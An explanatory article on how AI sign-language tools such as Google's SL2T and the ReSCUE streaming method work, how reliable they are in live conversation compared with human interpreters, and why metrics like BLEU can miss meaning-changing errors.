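# AI communication tools for deaf people: how reliable they are in live conversation, and whether they can stand in for interpreters

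## What does an interpreter do, and which parts of the job do the tools attempt?

A sign language interpreter translates a conversation between a person who signs and a person who speaks. Software now attempts parts of that work. Some programs turn signing into text, some caption speech, and some produce signing on a screen. In August 2026, a program that translates American Sign Language (ASL) into English text became available on a consumer phone, Google's Pixel 11.

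Lowercase "deaf" describes hearing status, while capitalized "Deaf" describes people who belong to a signing community and share its culture. Most people with hearing loss do not sign. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Imai and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1.5 billion people have hearing loss, while *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that 70 million deaf and hard of hearing people use a sign language. Someone who lost their hearing at sixty and never learned to sign has no use for a sign language interpreter, but may rely on captions every day.

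### Sign languages and their grammar

There is no universal sign language. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, counts more than 200 sign languages, and National Geographic counts more than 300. Countries that share a spoken language can have different sign languages. Hearing people in the United States, Australia and Britain speak English, but a fluent ASL signer may struggle to follow Auslan in Sydney, and British Sign Language (BSL) is different again. According to *Sign Languages*, a chapter in WALS, an atlas of the world's languages, sign languages have arisen wherever enough deaf people have formed a community, and linguists have shown since the 1960s that their grammar is as intricate as that of spoken languages.

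Signers express much of that grammar at the same time as the signs, and not only with their hands. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2027), a review by deaf and hearing researchers, describes the main features that a translator has to handle. Non-manual markers are movements of the face, head and torso that carry grammar. In many sign languages, raised eyebrows turn a statement into a yes/no question, and a shake of the head can negate a sentence that contains no sign for "not". A classifier is a handshape that stands for a kind of object and shows how it looks, moves or is placed. For example, a flat hand can stand for a car, and its path shows the car driving or parking. Signers also assign people and things to points in the space around them and refer back to them by pointing or looking there. They fingerspell names and technical terms,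 letter by letter. Ordinary dictionary signs may make up less than 60% of what people sign.

Linguists and engineers often write signs down as glosses, which are written labels for single signs, such as HOUSE. A string of glosses is not a translation. In *Participation Frameworks*, a chapter of *Sign Language Interpreting*, the linguist Melanie Metzger transcribes a pediatric appointment in which the doctor asks a deaf mother how many times her child has vomited since the illness began. The interpreter's version, in glosses, is START SICK, VOMIT, HOW OFTEN. These glosses omit the interpreter's shift from a backward lean to a forward one as she signed, a movement that can show time passing in ASL.

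ASL is a separate language from English, so written English is a second language for many signers, and they read it with very different degrees of ease. In *Predictors of Health Literacy Among Deaf American Sign Language Users*, McKee, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested how well 408 Deaf ASL users and 445 hearing English speakers could use health information. The Deaf group had 3.7 times the odds of an inadequate score. Their ASL proficiency and English reading level together accounted for about a third of the variation in their scores. The test exists in ASL as well as English, so the gap is not purely one of reading, and nobody in the study was reading captions. Still, the results give reason to doubt that captions give every deaf patient what a hearing patient gets from speech. Package inserts raise the same problem. 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*, a company release about signing avatars,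 describes written medical information as a barrier for many deaf people.

### The interpreter's work in a conversation

An interpreter has to understand ASL and produce English, then understand English and produce ASL, often within seconds. *ADA Requirements*, the US Department of Justice's guidance on the Americans with Disabilities Act, defines a "qualified" interpreter as someone who can interpret effectively, accurately and impartially, using any specialized vocabulary the setting demands, both receptively (understanding the deaf person) and expressively (conveying information back). The department calls these "two very different skill sets" in commentary reprinted on the website Corada.

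Interpreters mostly translate, but they also add utterances of their own. Metzger counted the utterances of two interpreters in medical interviews. In a real pediatric appointment, a professional produced 387, of which 29 (about 7%) were her own and not a version of something the doctor, nurse or mother had said. In a mock interview, a student interpreter added 15 of 117 (13%). Two encounters are too few to establish a typical rate, but the transcripts are detailed enough to see what the additions were for.

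Some of them managed turns. *Interaction and discourse*, John Benjamins' teaching material on sign linguistics, notes that a deaf person finds it very hard to break in while a hearing person is talking. The interpreter's delay makes it harder, because the deaf person may respond at what seems the right moment and collide with the speaker's next sentence. This happened in the mock interview when the doctor was advising the patient to limit milk and the patient asked what "limit" meant. The interpreter voiced the question, the doctor talked over it, and the interpreter voiced it again when the doctor had finished.

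Other additions filled gaps in understanding. When the doctor in the real appointment said that the child had bilateral otitis, the interpreter asked "he has what?" and the doctor explained that it was in both ears. When the mother used a local sign for a university clinic, the interpreter, who came from elsewhere, tilted her head, and the mother repeated the name. The interpreter also corrected herself. She began the question about vomiting with HOW MANY, which follows the English, changed it to HOW OFTEN, and redid the whole question after hearing the end of the doctor's sentence. She also pointed or shifted her body to show who was speaking, which a deaf person watching her cannot tell by ear.

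*Achieving understanding via interpreter participation in Sign Language / English Map Task dialogues* (Crawley, 2016) builds on earlier findings that interpreters take part in a dialogue as much as the people they serve, and examines what they do when someone has not seen, heard or understood something. Interpreters also make mistakes in this role. A pediatrician lost track of who the interpreter's "I" referred to and had to ask, "You tried or she tried?" A student, while explaining to a patient why the doctor had suddenly paused, missed part of what the doctor said next.

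Interpreters also fit their language to the signer. The mother's signing drew on English as well as ASL, and the interpreter followed her. The profession treats such adjustment as a duty. Under the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf's *NAD-RID Code of Professional Conduct* (2005), interpreters assess the situation before and during the assignment, correct their errors promptly, keep what they learn confidential, and call in support when they need it, such as a certified deaf interpreter for someone who has had little exposure to any formal language. The Registry can hold its members to the code through its Ethical Practices System, whose revised procedures it describes in *EPS Policy and Enforcement Procedures in ASL*. A deaf patient who gets a bad interpretation from a certified interpreter can therefore seek to hold that person responsible through a professional body.

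### The human services

Interpreting comes in several forms, and a tool may compare well with one and poorly with another. On-site interpreters are in the room, while video remote interpreting uses a human interpreter over a video link. *ADA Requirements* requires video without lag or blur, a picture large enough to show the face, arms, hands and fingers of both the interpreter and the signer, clear sound, and staff who can set up the link quickly. Even then, it will not work for a patient whose injury keeps them from seeing the screen.

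In a video relay phone call, the deaf caller signs to an interpreter on video, and the interpreter speaks to the other party, who is on an ordinary phone. The service is free to callers in the United States. *Video Relay Services*, a consumer guide from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, attributes the service's popularity to signed conversation being faster than typed relay calls.

CART (Communication Access Realtime Translation) is live captioning typed by a trained person, on site or remotely. Despite the name, the captioner does not translate between languages. The captions are in English for people who read English, and the service does not help a signer who wants to reply in ASL.

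### Three kinds of tool

Early attempts to automate interpreting dealt with much less than a conversation. Around 1990, researchers used data gloves and motion capture to recognize single signs. Google DeepMind says gloves failed because sign languages are not "English on the hands". Later in the 1990s, researchers moved to video and to continuous signing, where no pause marks the end of one sign and the start of the next, but their systems still produced labels for signs, called glosses, rather than sentences. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues date the change to 2018, when Camgoz and colleagues treated sign-to-text as a translation problem that one neural network could learn from start to finish. Many newer systems skip glosses.

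Sign-to-text is the automatic translation of signing into written language. Google's SL2T model, the one in the Pixel 11, works from the coordinates of points on the signer's body, face and hands (pose landmarks) rather than from the video itself. *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026) describes the release as a free tool for web searches, messages and similar tasks.

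Automatic captions are text that software produces from speech. Sorenson's *AI Translation vs Human Interpreters* (2026) describes a typical product, which lets people at a meeting scan a code and read the speaker's words on their own devices. Sorenson sells both captions and interpreting, and it tells customers to book an ASL interpreter as well when a deaf participant signs. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, but there is also a practical reason for it, because signers who rely on captions have to read English and can't use the captions to answer in ASL.

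In generated signing, a computer turns text or speech into signing by an animated figure or a synthetic video of a person. The company Signapse offers it in BSL and ASL for live streams, public signs and events through its *AI Sign Language Translator*. It is the only one of the tools that delivers a hearing person's words in ASL to a deaf person who prefers ASL to English.

Each tool works in one direction. Sign-to-text conveys what the deaf person signs, and captions or generated signing convey what the hearing person says, so a two-way conversation needs a tool for each direction. Google's Live Transcribe app combines captions with signed replies.

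### One exchange at a pharmacy counter

Suppose a deaf woman who signs ASL comes to collect a new prescription from a pharmacist who knows no ASL. A phone between them runs captions and sign-to-text. She signs to the front camera, and English text appears on the outer display (Yuan, 2026, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*). Generated signing could replace the captions if the pharmacy had a screen for it.

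| Step in the exchange | What a tool covers | What the two people must do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist asks for her name and date of birth | Captions or generated signing | Speak toward the phone; make sure she is looking at the screen |
| She fingerspells her name and signs the date | Sign-to-text | Keep her hands and face in view; check the spelling |
| The pharmacist asks which other medicines she takes | Captions or generated signing | Notice if a drug name has come out wrong |
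| She signs that she has stopped taking one of them | Sign-to-text | Make sure that "stopped" reached the pharmacist |
| She wants to interrupt the explanation of the dose | Nothing until she starts signing | Get the pharmacist's attention and agree whose turn it is |
| The pharmacist checks that she has understood | Captions one way, sign-to-text the other | Judge whether a nod means yes; find another wording if it does not |

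The tools cover the translation in nearly every row. The right-hand column contains much of what the interpreters in Metzger's transcripts added themselves. An interpreter at this counter would also know both languages, and without one there may be nobody who does. The pharmacist cannot compare the English with the signing, and the customer can check the translation only if she sees the display and reads English well.

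Latency is the delay between what someone signs or says and the output the other person sees. If it is long, the pharmacist may ask the next question before the answer to the last one appears. A hallucination is output that reads well but has no basis in what anyone signed or said, such as a sentence that appears while the customer is only reaching for her wallet. A critical error changes the meaning enough to alter what someone decides or does. If "I have stopped taking blood thinners" reaches the pharmacist as "I take blood thinners", the sentence is grammatical, but the pharmacist's advice may be wrong.

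How much of this matters depends on what the tool replaces. The Justice Department accepts written notes for a simple question in a shop, and its *Communicating Effectively with People with Disabilities* adds that a small store without advance notice may be able to handle a routine purchase with pen and paper. It also says that a patient who signs will generally need an interpreter to give a medical history or discuss a serious diagnosis. Both kinds of conversation can happen at a pharmacy counter within minutes. When a customer picks up a repeat prescription, the alternative to the phone is a notepad, since interpreters are scarce and few pharmacies would book one for that. Google's testers found signing in ASL faster and more natural than typing in English. But when the pharmacist asks what other medicines the customer takes, the conversation has moved into medical history, where a customer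 who signs will generally need an interpreter.

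## How does a phone turn signing into text while the person is still signing?

When the customer at the pharmacy counter signs to a Pixel 11, the phone reduces the camera picture to a set of moving points, and a Google server turns the points into English while she is still signing. Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard’s sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*, reported on December 1 that the feature was coming to select other phones with both Android 17 and Gemini Intelligence, a set of AI features found only on recent models such as the Pixel 10 series, Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and Motorola's Signature 27.

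### Points instead of pictures

A tracking program on the phone, MediaPipe Holistic, locates the customer's shoulders, elbows, wrists, finger joints and facial features, and can produce more than 500 pose landmarks per frame. According to Google DeepMind, only the landmarks' coordinates go to the server, so the phone can discard the video at once. SL2T therefore never receives details unrelated to signing, such as her coat, the shelves behind her and the lighting.

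The server therefore never receives images of her face or the people behind her. Landmarks can also improve the translation. Jang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* that landmarks remove differences in clothing and lighting. This helps because three widely used collections of signing videos contain only 9, 11 and 39 signers, and a model trained on so few people can easily pick up on their appearance.

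*Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (O'Brien, Sant and colleagues, 2026) describes the anonymity that the points provide as partial, because they still record how a particular person moves. The points also carry the message, so if the customer fingerspells the name of her drug, the server receives it even without an image of her face.

Any detail the tracker misses is lost before translation starts. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect by training the same translation program with eight different trackers on German weather broadcasts interpreted into sign language. In 20 randomly chosen videos, the tracker MediaPipe lost the left hand in 20% of the frames that showed signing, the right hand in 24%, and both in 9%. It usually lost all the points of a hand at once, so the translation program received zeros where the fingers should have been. Overlapping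 hands are a common cause of trouble. Of 15 signs in which one hand or arm covered the other, MediaPipe handled 11 acceptably, while Sapiens, a much larger tracker, handled all 15.

Better tracking gave somewhat better translations. The researchers scored them with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Translations based on MediaPipe's landmarks scored 10.3, compared with 11.5 for Sapiens and 11.7 for SDPose, another large tracker. But Sapiens ran about twenty times slower than MediaPipe on an ordinary processor, which makes it poorly suited to a phone. The broadcasts were low-resolution, and a phone a short distance from the signer records a sharper picture, so MediaPipe may lose track of the hands less often at the pharmacy counter than it did in these videos.

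Many signers silently form a spoken word with their lips while they make a sign, and this mouthing can distinguish signs whose hand movements look alike. Jang and colleagues found that landmarks do not fully capture mouthing, or the tongue and teeth, so they kept 203 landmarks for the face, body and hands and added a small grayscale video of the lips, which a lip-reading network processes. If a phone used this method but translated on a server, it would have to send the server either video of the customer's mouth or features computed from it.

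In an April 2026 comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, systems that worked from full video still translated better than those that worked from landmarks. SL2T, using landmarks alone, then beat every earlier published score on a leading ASL benchmark. The detail that landmarks leave out still matters, but this result suggests that a large amount of training data can make up for much of it.

### Translation without glosses

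Earlier systems often used one program to label each sign with a gloss and another to turn the labels into a sentence. SL2T translates coordinates directly into English.

A gloss string leaves out information that the second program needs. For example, it may not record the raised eyebrows that turn a signed statement into a question. Google DeepMind gives this as one reason for dropping glosses, along with the loss of what signers express through space. A fixed list of glosses also limits the vocabulary, and someone has to write the labels by hand. Without glosses, developers can train on any signing video with a translation, so quality can improve as they collect more video.

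Google DeepMind trained SL2T on more than 100,000 hours of data in more than 50 sign languages, including about 25,000 hours of ASL. The full dataset is about thirty times the size of YouTube-SL-25, which Tanzer and Zhang built from captioned YouTube videos. YouTube-SL-25 has just over 3,000 hours in more than 25 sign languages and was the largest collection of its kind when they released it. The two totals may not be directly comparable, because Google DeepMind did not say, when it announced the model, how many of its hours came with translations.

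One model learns all the sign languages together. In Google DeepMind's experiments it outperformed models that had learned a single language, probably because sign languages share some structure that the model can reuse. Jang and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale, pretraining their model on 2,700 hours of British and American signing. They still used word labels at first, training the network to recognize single signs from automatically produced English labels before it learned to translate whole stretches of signing without labels.

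Someone who holds the phone while signing has only one hand free, but most recorded signing uses both. Yuan, a product manager at Google, says the feature accepts one-handed signing. Google DeepMind worked specifically on this and on accuracy for the 10% of signers who are left-handed.

### Why live translation is harder than translating a clip

Most research systems translate pre-cut clips that each contain exactly one sentence, and they process the whole clip before producing any text. At a pharmacy counter, nobody cuts the customer's signing into sentences, and the pharmacist doesn't want to wait until the customer has finished signing.

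The ends of signed sentences are hard to find because pauses are an unreliable guide. In How2Sign-Long, a test set of continuous ASL instruction videos, 56% of the gaps between neighboring sentences are shorter than ten frames, about a third of a second. Elsewhere in the same videos, the signer stops for as long as 36 seconds.

Pauses can also look like signing. A program that captions speech can often recognize a pause by the silence, but a signer's hands may keep moving during one, such as when she reaches for her wallet or pushes back her hair. A translation model trained only on signing may produce a sentence for these movements, which is one source of hallucination.

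Word order also causes trouble, because an ASL signer can name the topic first and comment on it afterwards, so the sign that decides the meaning may come last. A program has to either wait for that sign or guess. Interpreters face the same problem, which is why the one in Metzger's pediatric transcript had to redo her question.

One established method, wait-*k*, waits for a fixed number (*k*) of source units, such as signs, and then produces output at a steady rate as more arrive. It cannot revise what it has already produced, so a negation that arrives late makes the start of the translation wrong. *Simultaneous Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) applies wait-*k* to translation directly from one sign language into another and studies word-order differences as a separate problem. Mistakes are easier to correct in text than in signed output, because a figure on a screen cannot take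 back signs the viewer has already seen.

### How ReSCUE decides what to show

Google DeepMind says it worked on streaming latency, but its announcement of SL2T did not explain how the model decides when to show or change a word. *ReSCUE* (Ren, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a complete method for the same task, which also works from landmarks alone and without glosses. Google's method may differ, but any system of this kind has to deal with the same problems.

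ReSCUE receives the video in chunks of 15 frames, which is half a second at 30 frames per second, and stores the chunks of the current sentence in a buffer. Each time a chunk arrives, it translates the whole buffer again. This method, called re-translation, lets the program correct a guess as more signing comes in.

Training has to prepare the model for what it will meet in the buffer. Ren and colleagues made three kinds of extra training examples from ordinary sentence clips:

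- They cut half of the examples short, and cut the written translation by the same proportion. A model that has seen only complete sentences tends to finish a sentence, with a full stop, after a few signs.
- They added stretches without signing and taught the model to answer them with a special silence marker. To find these stretches they used a simple rule about how fast the wrists moved and how high the hands were. It caught 73% of the silent frames in a check against human labels, and 90% of the frames it picked really were silent.
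- They joined neighboring sentences, so that the model learned what it looks like when one sentence ends and another starts.

Cutting the translation in proportion to the video is a crude method. If the customer signs "I stopped taking blood thinners" with STOP last, the first half of the video is paired with English that already includes "stopped", before she has signed it. The model learns from such pairs to guess ahead, and it will sometimes guess wrong.

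Without further measures, re-translation makes the text flicker. A small change in the model's probabilities can rewrite the whole line every half second, and nobody can read a line that keeps changing. ReSCUE therefore favors the words it showed at the previous step. For each position in the sentence, it adjusts the probability of every candidate word *w*:

*P*biased(*w*) = (1 − *β*) × *P*(*w*) + *β* × *I*(*w*)

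Here *P*(*w*) is the probability that the model gives the word *w*, *I*(*w*) is 1 if *w* stood in that position at the previous step and 0 otherwise, and *β* sets the strength of the bias. Ren and colleagues use *β* = 0.2. If there were only two candidate words, a new word would replace the old one only if its probability was higher by more than *β*/(1 − *β*), or 0.25. In practice this threshold is approximate, because the program compares several whole sentences at once. Once the new translation differs from the old one at some position, the bias switches off for the rest of the sentence, so the program can freely correct everything that follows.

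ReSCUE also withholds the last *k* tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) of each translation, because they are based on the least evidence.

Finally, the program treats a sentence as finished once a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark appears in the part of the translation it shows. After that, the text cannot change, and the program clears the matching signing from the buffer. A full stop at the very end of a translation is among the withheld tokens, so it cannot end the sentence until something follows it, either the silence marker or the start of another sentence.

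### One sentence in three steps

In this invented, simplified example, the customer signs the drug first, then that she takes it, then that she has stopped. In glosses, which ReSCUE does not use, this is BLOOD THIN MEDICINE, ME TAKE, STOP. Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, and the program withholds one token (*k* = 1).

| Time | What she has signed so far | Full translation at this step | Text on the display |
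|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | BLOOD THIN MEDICINE | I take blood | I take |
| 2.5 s | BLOOD THIN MEDICINE, ME TAKE | I take blood thinners. | I take blood thinners |
| 3.5 s | BLOOD THIN MEDICINE, ME TAKE, STOP; then she lowers her hands | I stopped taking blood thinners. (silence marker) | I stopped taking blood thinners. |

After 1.5 seconds, the translation already contains a verb that the signer has not signed. After 2.5 seconds, the display shows a complete but false statement. The program has not finalized the sentence, because it is still withholding the full stop. The missing full stop is the pharmacist's only sign that the text may still change, and a reader in a hurry will not notice it.

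When STOP arrives, "stopped" has to overcome the bias toward "take", the word already chosen. Suppose the model gives "stopped" a probability of 0.80 and "take" 0.10. With *β* = 0.2, the adjusted values are 0.64 and 0.28, and "stopped" wins. But if she signs STOP quickly or the tracker loses her hand, the model might give "stopped" only 0.55 and "take" 0.40. The adjusted values are then 0.44 and 0.52, so "take" stays even though the model gave "stopped" a higher probability. When she lowers her hands, the silence marker pushes the full stop into view, and the program permanently commits "I take blood thinners."

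If she had gone straight on to another sentence, ReSCUE would have kept the next sentence's opening signs, because it cuts the buffer at the chunk where the full stop first appeared in the translation, even though it commits to the translation a little later.

### What speed costs

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CSL-Daily, a collection of Chinese Sign Language sentences about everyday life. They measured delay as average lagging, which compares when each word reaches its final form with when an ideal translator, spreading the sentence evenly over the clip, would produce it. A system that waits for the whole clip lags by the clip's full length, which averages 4,259 ms in this test set.

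| System | Average lagging | BLEU | Tokens erased per token of final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSCUE, withholding nothing (*k* = 0) | 693 ms | 23.32 | 0.39 |
| ReSCUE, withholding six tokens (*k* = 6) | 2,438 ms | 24.72 | 0.05 |
| ReSCUE without the bias (*β* = 0, *k* = 0) | 1,711 ms | 25.49 | 1.79 |
| Uni-Sign, after the whole clip | 4,259 ms | 25.61 | 0 |
| CV-SLT, after the whole clip | 4,259 ms | 28.94 | 0 |

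Withholding six tokens adds about 1.7 seconds of delay and improves BLEU by only 1.4 points. Its larger benefit is a steadier display, which erases about an eighth as much text. The fast setting may well be better for a quick question at a pharmacy counter, provided the pharmacist waits for the sentence to stop changing before acting on it.

Without the bias, ReSCUE scores within 0.12 points of Uni-Sign, an offline system with a similar design whose pretrained weights ReSCUE starts from. When a clip ends, re-translation has seen all of it, as an offline system has, so starting early barely lowers the accuracy of the final text. The bias toward keeping earlier words lowers the score from 25.49 to 23.32, and a stronger bias lowers it further. At *β* = 0.3, the fastest setting scores 21.58. CV-SLT's further lead of about three points reflects a better offline translator.

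BLEU measures only the final text, so a wrong word that is on the display for a second and then disappears does not lower the score, although the pharmacist may have read it. The unbiased version had the best BLEU of the three ReSCUE settings, but it erased nearly two tokens for every one it kept.

Earlier live systems did much worse. SimulSLT, which uses wait-*k*, scored 12.30 with a lag of 1,427 ms, and CTL++, a 2024 system, scored 14.13 at 1,163 ms. Some of ReSCUE's advantage probably comes from Uni-Sign's pretraining on Chinese news signing, and the comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the streaming method.

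On a real device, computing time also adds delay. On a single consumer graphics card, a ReSCUE step took 115 ms on average, and 95% of steps took 225 ms or less, well under the half second between chunks. With the longest buffer tested, 525 frames, a step took 1,248 ms. A phone that sends its landmarks to a server also has to wait for the network. *Simultaneous Translation between Sign Languages* argues that the usual measures can underestimate delay when the output is signing, and proposes one that counts the time needed to receive the source, compute the translation and play the signs.

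### Longer signing

A conversation at a pharmacy counter runs over many sentences, so results on long videos reflect it better than results on single clips. Ren and colleagues built two test sets of long videos: How2Sign-Long, with 297 ASL videos averaging 54 seconds, and CSL-Story, with 12 videos of fairy tales in Chinese Sign Language. Uni-Sign did very poorly when given whole videos, scoring 0.51 on the ASL set and 2.10 on the stories, because it had been trained to translate one sentence at a time.

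The researchers then gave Uni-Sign the correct start and end of every sentence, which no live system has. With that help, it scored 15.59 on the ASL videos, while ReSCUE, which had to find the boundaries itself, scored 14.71. On the stories, ReSCUE scored 23.64. Ren and colleagues report both 24.80 and 26.63 for Uni-Sign on the stories, so the gap is between one and three points.

Finding sentences while the person is still signing is therefore a small problem compared with translating them. Translation quality on the ASL videos is low. Ren and colleagues list among their successes a passage from a nail-painting lesson in which a line of "about a hundred and ten" degrees came out as "about ten degrees".

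On the stories, BLEU fell from 23.64 to 21.89 when the training left out the shortened clips, to 19.26 without the silence examples, and to 9.85 without the joined sentences. Removing commitment altogether lowered the score to 7.91, as the buffer kept growing and the program treated the whole story as one sentence.

The delay on long videos is harder to measure. By average lagging, ReSCUE was about 1.6 seconds behind the signer on both sets, but writing too much lowers this figure. One of the weakened versions scored minus 2.5 seconds, as if the translation had run ahead of the signer. A corrected measure, which Ren and colleagues prefer for long videos, gives a delay of 2.7 seconds on the stories and 3.4 seconds on the ASL videos.

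ReSCUE also miscounts sentences. The ASL videos average 14 sentences, and its count of committed sentences was off by 3.5 on average and by 21 in the worst case. On the stories, it was off by 0.8 on average.

Ren and colleagues describe three errors. In one ASL video, the signer began a name that starts with O. The model misread the letter as "OK", ended the sentence there and committed it after two chunks, or one second of signing. In a boxing lesson, it waited too long to end a sentence. The display correctly mentioned the "basic position" at first, but later re-translations replaced it with a phrase about putting your foot on the ground, and the program committed that version. In a third video, the model mistook the first second of signing for a pause and discarded it. The sentence began "When I lock underneath my legs", but the translation started with "You can see", so it no longer had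 the signer as its subject.

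## What do benchmark scores say about accuracy, and what do they miss?

Developers usually report the accuracy of sign-to-text as a score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of signed recordings with a written reference text for each sentence. A program compares each translation with its reference and produces a score for the whole set. For example, Google DeepMind reported that SL2T, the model in the Pixel 11, scored 70 on a measure called BLEURT, on a test where a Deaf signer had earlier scored 64.6. This does not mean that 70% of SL2T's sentences are correct. Whether it means that SL2T translates better than a person depends on how the measure works and what the person had to do.

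### BLEU and a missing "not"

Suppose a deaf pharmacist signs a warning to a hearing customer that means "do not take this with food". One program translates it as "take this with food", which could harm the customer. Another translates it as "avoid eating when you take this", which is safe.

To calculate BLEU, the scoring program works out what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference, and does the same for pairs, triples and runs of four words. It then combines the four shares, called precisions (*p*₁ to *p*₄), and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

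BLEU = 100 × BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* the number in the output. Without it, a program could get a perfect score by producing only the few words most likely to be correct.

| Part of the calculation | "take this with food" | "avoid eating when you take this" |
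|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| Pairs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Triples | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(−0.5) = 0.61 | 1 |
| BLEU | 61 | 0 |

The dangerous translation scores 61 and the safe one scores 0. Every word in "take this with food" comes from the reference, so all four precisions are 1, and the only deduction is for length. That deduction depends on how many words are missing, not which ones, so dropping "do not" lowers the score exactly as much as dropping "so please" would.

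A single zero among the precisions makes the whole score zero, so many scoring programs replace zeros with small values, a step called smoothing. Under one common smoothing method, "avoid eating when you take this" scores about 16, still far below the dangerous version. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, adding up matches from all the sentences before calculating the precisions. This makes the score more stable, but a sentence that has lost its "not" still adds many more matches to the total than a safe paraphrase does.

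### BLEURT and judges built on language models

BLEURT, which Sellam, Das and Parikh introduced in 2020, is a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation. Its developers trained it on sentence pairs that people had rated, so its score predicts the rating a person would give. Most scores fall between 0 and 1, and researchers often multiply them by 100. BLEURT can give a good score to a translation that shares few words with the reference, but it may not give a low score when one small word changes the meaning of a sentence.

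*A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) tested six automatic measures on the output of four programs, which translated 642 German Sign Language sentences from weather forecasts. The measures were BLEU, chrF, ROUGE, BLEURT, G-Eval and GEMBA. BLEU, chrF and ROUGE compare the text of a translation with a reference translation. chrF counts shared runs of characters, and the version of ROUGE used in the study looks for the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order. G-Eval and GEMBA are instructions for using a large language model as a judge. With G-Eval, the model rates adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and fluency from 1 to 5. With GEMBA, it gives a single score from 0 to 100.

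The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to reword every translation, and scored the reworded versions. If a measure tracks meaning, its scores should hardly change.

| System | BLEU, before and after rewording | BLEURT, before and after | GEMBA (average of four judges), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signformer | 14.8 → 5.7 | 42.5 → 45.2 | 58.8 → 60.1 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 → 10.0 | 48.4 → 53.7 | 62.9 → 68.0 |
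| SpaMo | 22.2 → 9.3 | 54.2 → 55.8 | 69.9 → 71.6 |
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 → 12.7 | 59.7 → 60.4 | 75.5 → 76.8 |

Rewording the text cut BLEU scores by more than half for every system, while chrF and ROUGE scores fell less. BLEURT scores rose slightly, though only SEM-SLT's rise clearly exceeded the margin of error. The language-model judges also tended to prefer the reworded text. Yazdani and colleagues suspect that the judges favor text written by a language model, but rewording may also have repaired some clumsy sentences.

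The choice of measure can change which system looks better. SEM-SLT scores slightly higher than SpaMo on BLEU but almost six points lower on BLEURT. The choice of judge model matters even more. GEMBA gave TwoStream-SLT, the best of the four systems, 64.6 with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, but gave Signformer, the worst, 74.8 with Qwen3-8B. A GEMBA score is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which model produced it. The four judges were small or medium-sized models, so stronger ones might agree more.

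Yazdani and colleagues also studied hallucinations, using translations with no planted errors. Llama-3-70B compared each translation with its reference and sorted it into one of four grades, based on how many words were unrelated to the reference. One or two such words counted as a "small" hallucination, and nearly all of them as a "full" one. Scores on every measure fell as the grade got worse. BLEU dropped most sharply, while BLEURT and GEMBA stayed comparatively high for fluent sentences with only a little invented content. In one case, the reference was a forecast that the weather would slowly calm down over the weekend, but the translation was a forecast of calm, fairly dry winter weather. GEMBA scored the translation 65, then 85 after rewording, although the invented dry winter weather was still there. In most of the hallucinated examples the researchers looked at, however, rewording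 left the score unchanged or lowered it.

Even TwoStream-SLT, which did best on every measure, had at least one hallucinated word in 346 of the 642 sentences by this grading. An average score of 28 or 75 does not show that proportion.

The grading counts only words that a program has added. If a program turned "Don't take this with food" into "Take this with food," the result would count as free of hallucination. The study is therefore good evidence about invented content but much weaker evidence about omissions like this one. It also used no human raters. A language model graded hallucinations using the reference text, without access to the signing.

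Yazdani and colleagues recommend reporting BLEURT or a language-model judge alongside the older measures. They also call for measures that use the video as well as the text, and for judgments by native signers. Extra reference texts help too, and every system's BLEU score was higher when the researchers used eleven references per sentence instead of one.

### The FLEURS-ASL test

SL2T's score of 70 comes from *FLEURS-ASL* (Tanzer, 2024), which extended to ASL a family of benchmarks that already covered 200 written and 102 spoken languages. The sentences come from English Wikipedia. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters, who are Deaf or hard of hearing professionals with native or near-native ASL, translated them into ASL and recorded themselves. They spent five to six hours preparing for each hour of finished video. Tanzer checked the recordings and sent some back when the signer had accidentally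 left out a detail. The benchmark contains 1,749 sentences from 495 short articles, about seven and a half hours in all.

This is much more careful than usual. The signers in How2Sign, the older standard test for ASL, translated live after looking through the material once, and they left their mistakes in the recordings.

For the human baseline, Tanzer hired a native Deaf signer with a professional background in sign language education. The annotator translated 40 clips back into English, eight from each interpreter and each containing one sentence, and could replay them or slow them down. After each clip, the annotator also translated the whole article it came from. The single sentences scored 13.0 BLEU and 64.6 BLEURT, and the whole articles scored 13.5 BLEU. (BLEURT does not suit long texts.)

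Differences in wording account for much of the fluent signer's low score of 13 out of 100. One reference begins "Courier companies are well paid for delivering things quickly", and the annotator wrote "Courier companies are paid well for fast delivery". The two share no run of four words, so this translation alone would score 0 without smoothing.

BLEU was also lower when the signing was further from English. The annotator's BLEU was 12.1, 16.1 and 21.7 for the three interpreters who, Tanzer notes, stayed closer to English sentence structure, and 9.0 and 6.5 for the two who rearranged sentences more freely. BLEURT varied much less, from 60.6 to 68.5. Eight sentences per signer are too few to be sure of the pattern, but BLEU counts shared word sequences, so it should favor signing that follows English structure. A developer who tuned a system for BLEU could end up with one that works best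 on English-like signing.

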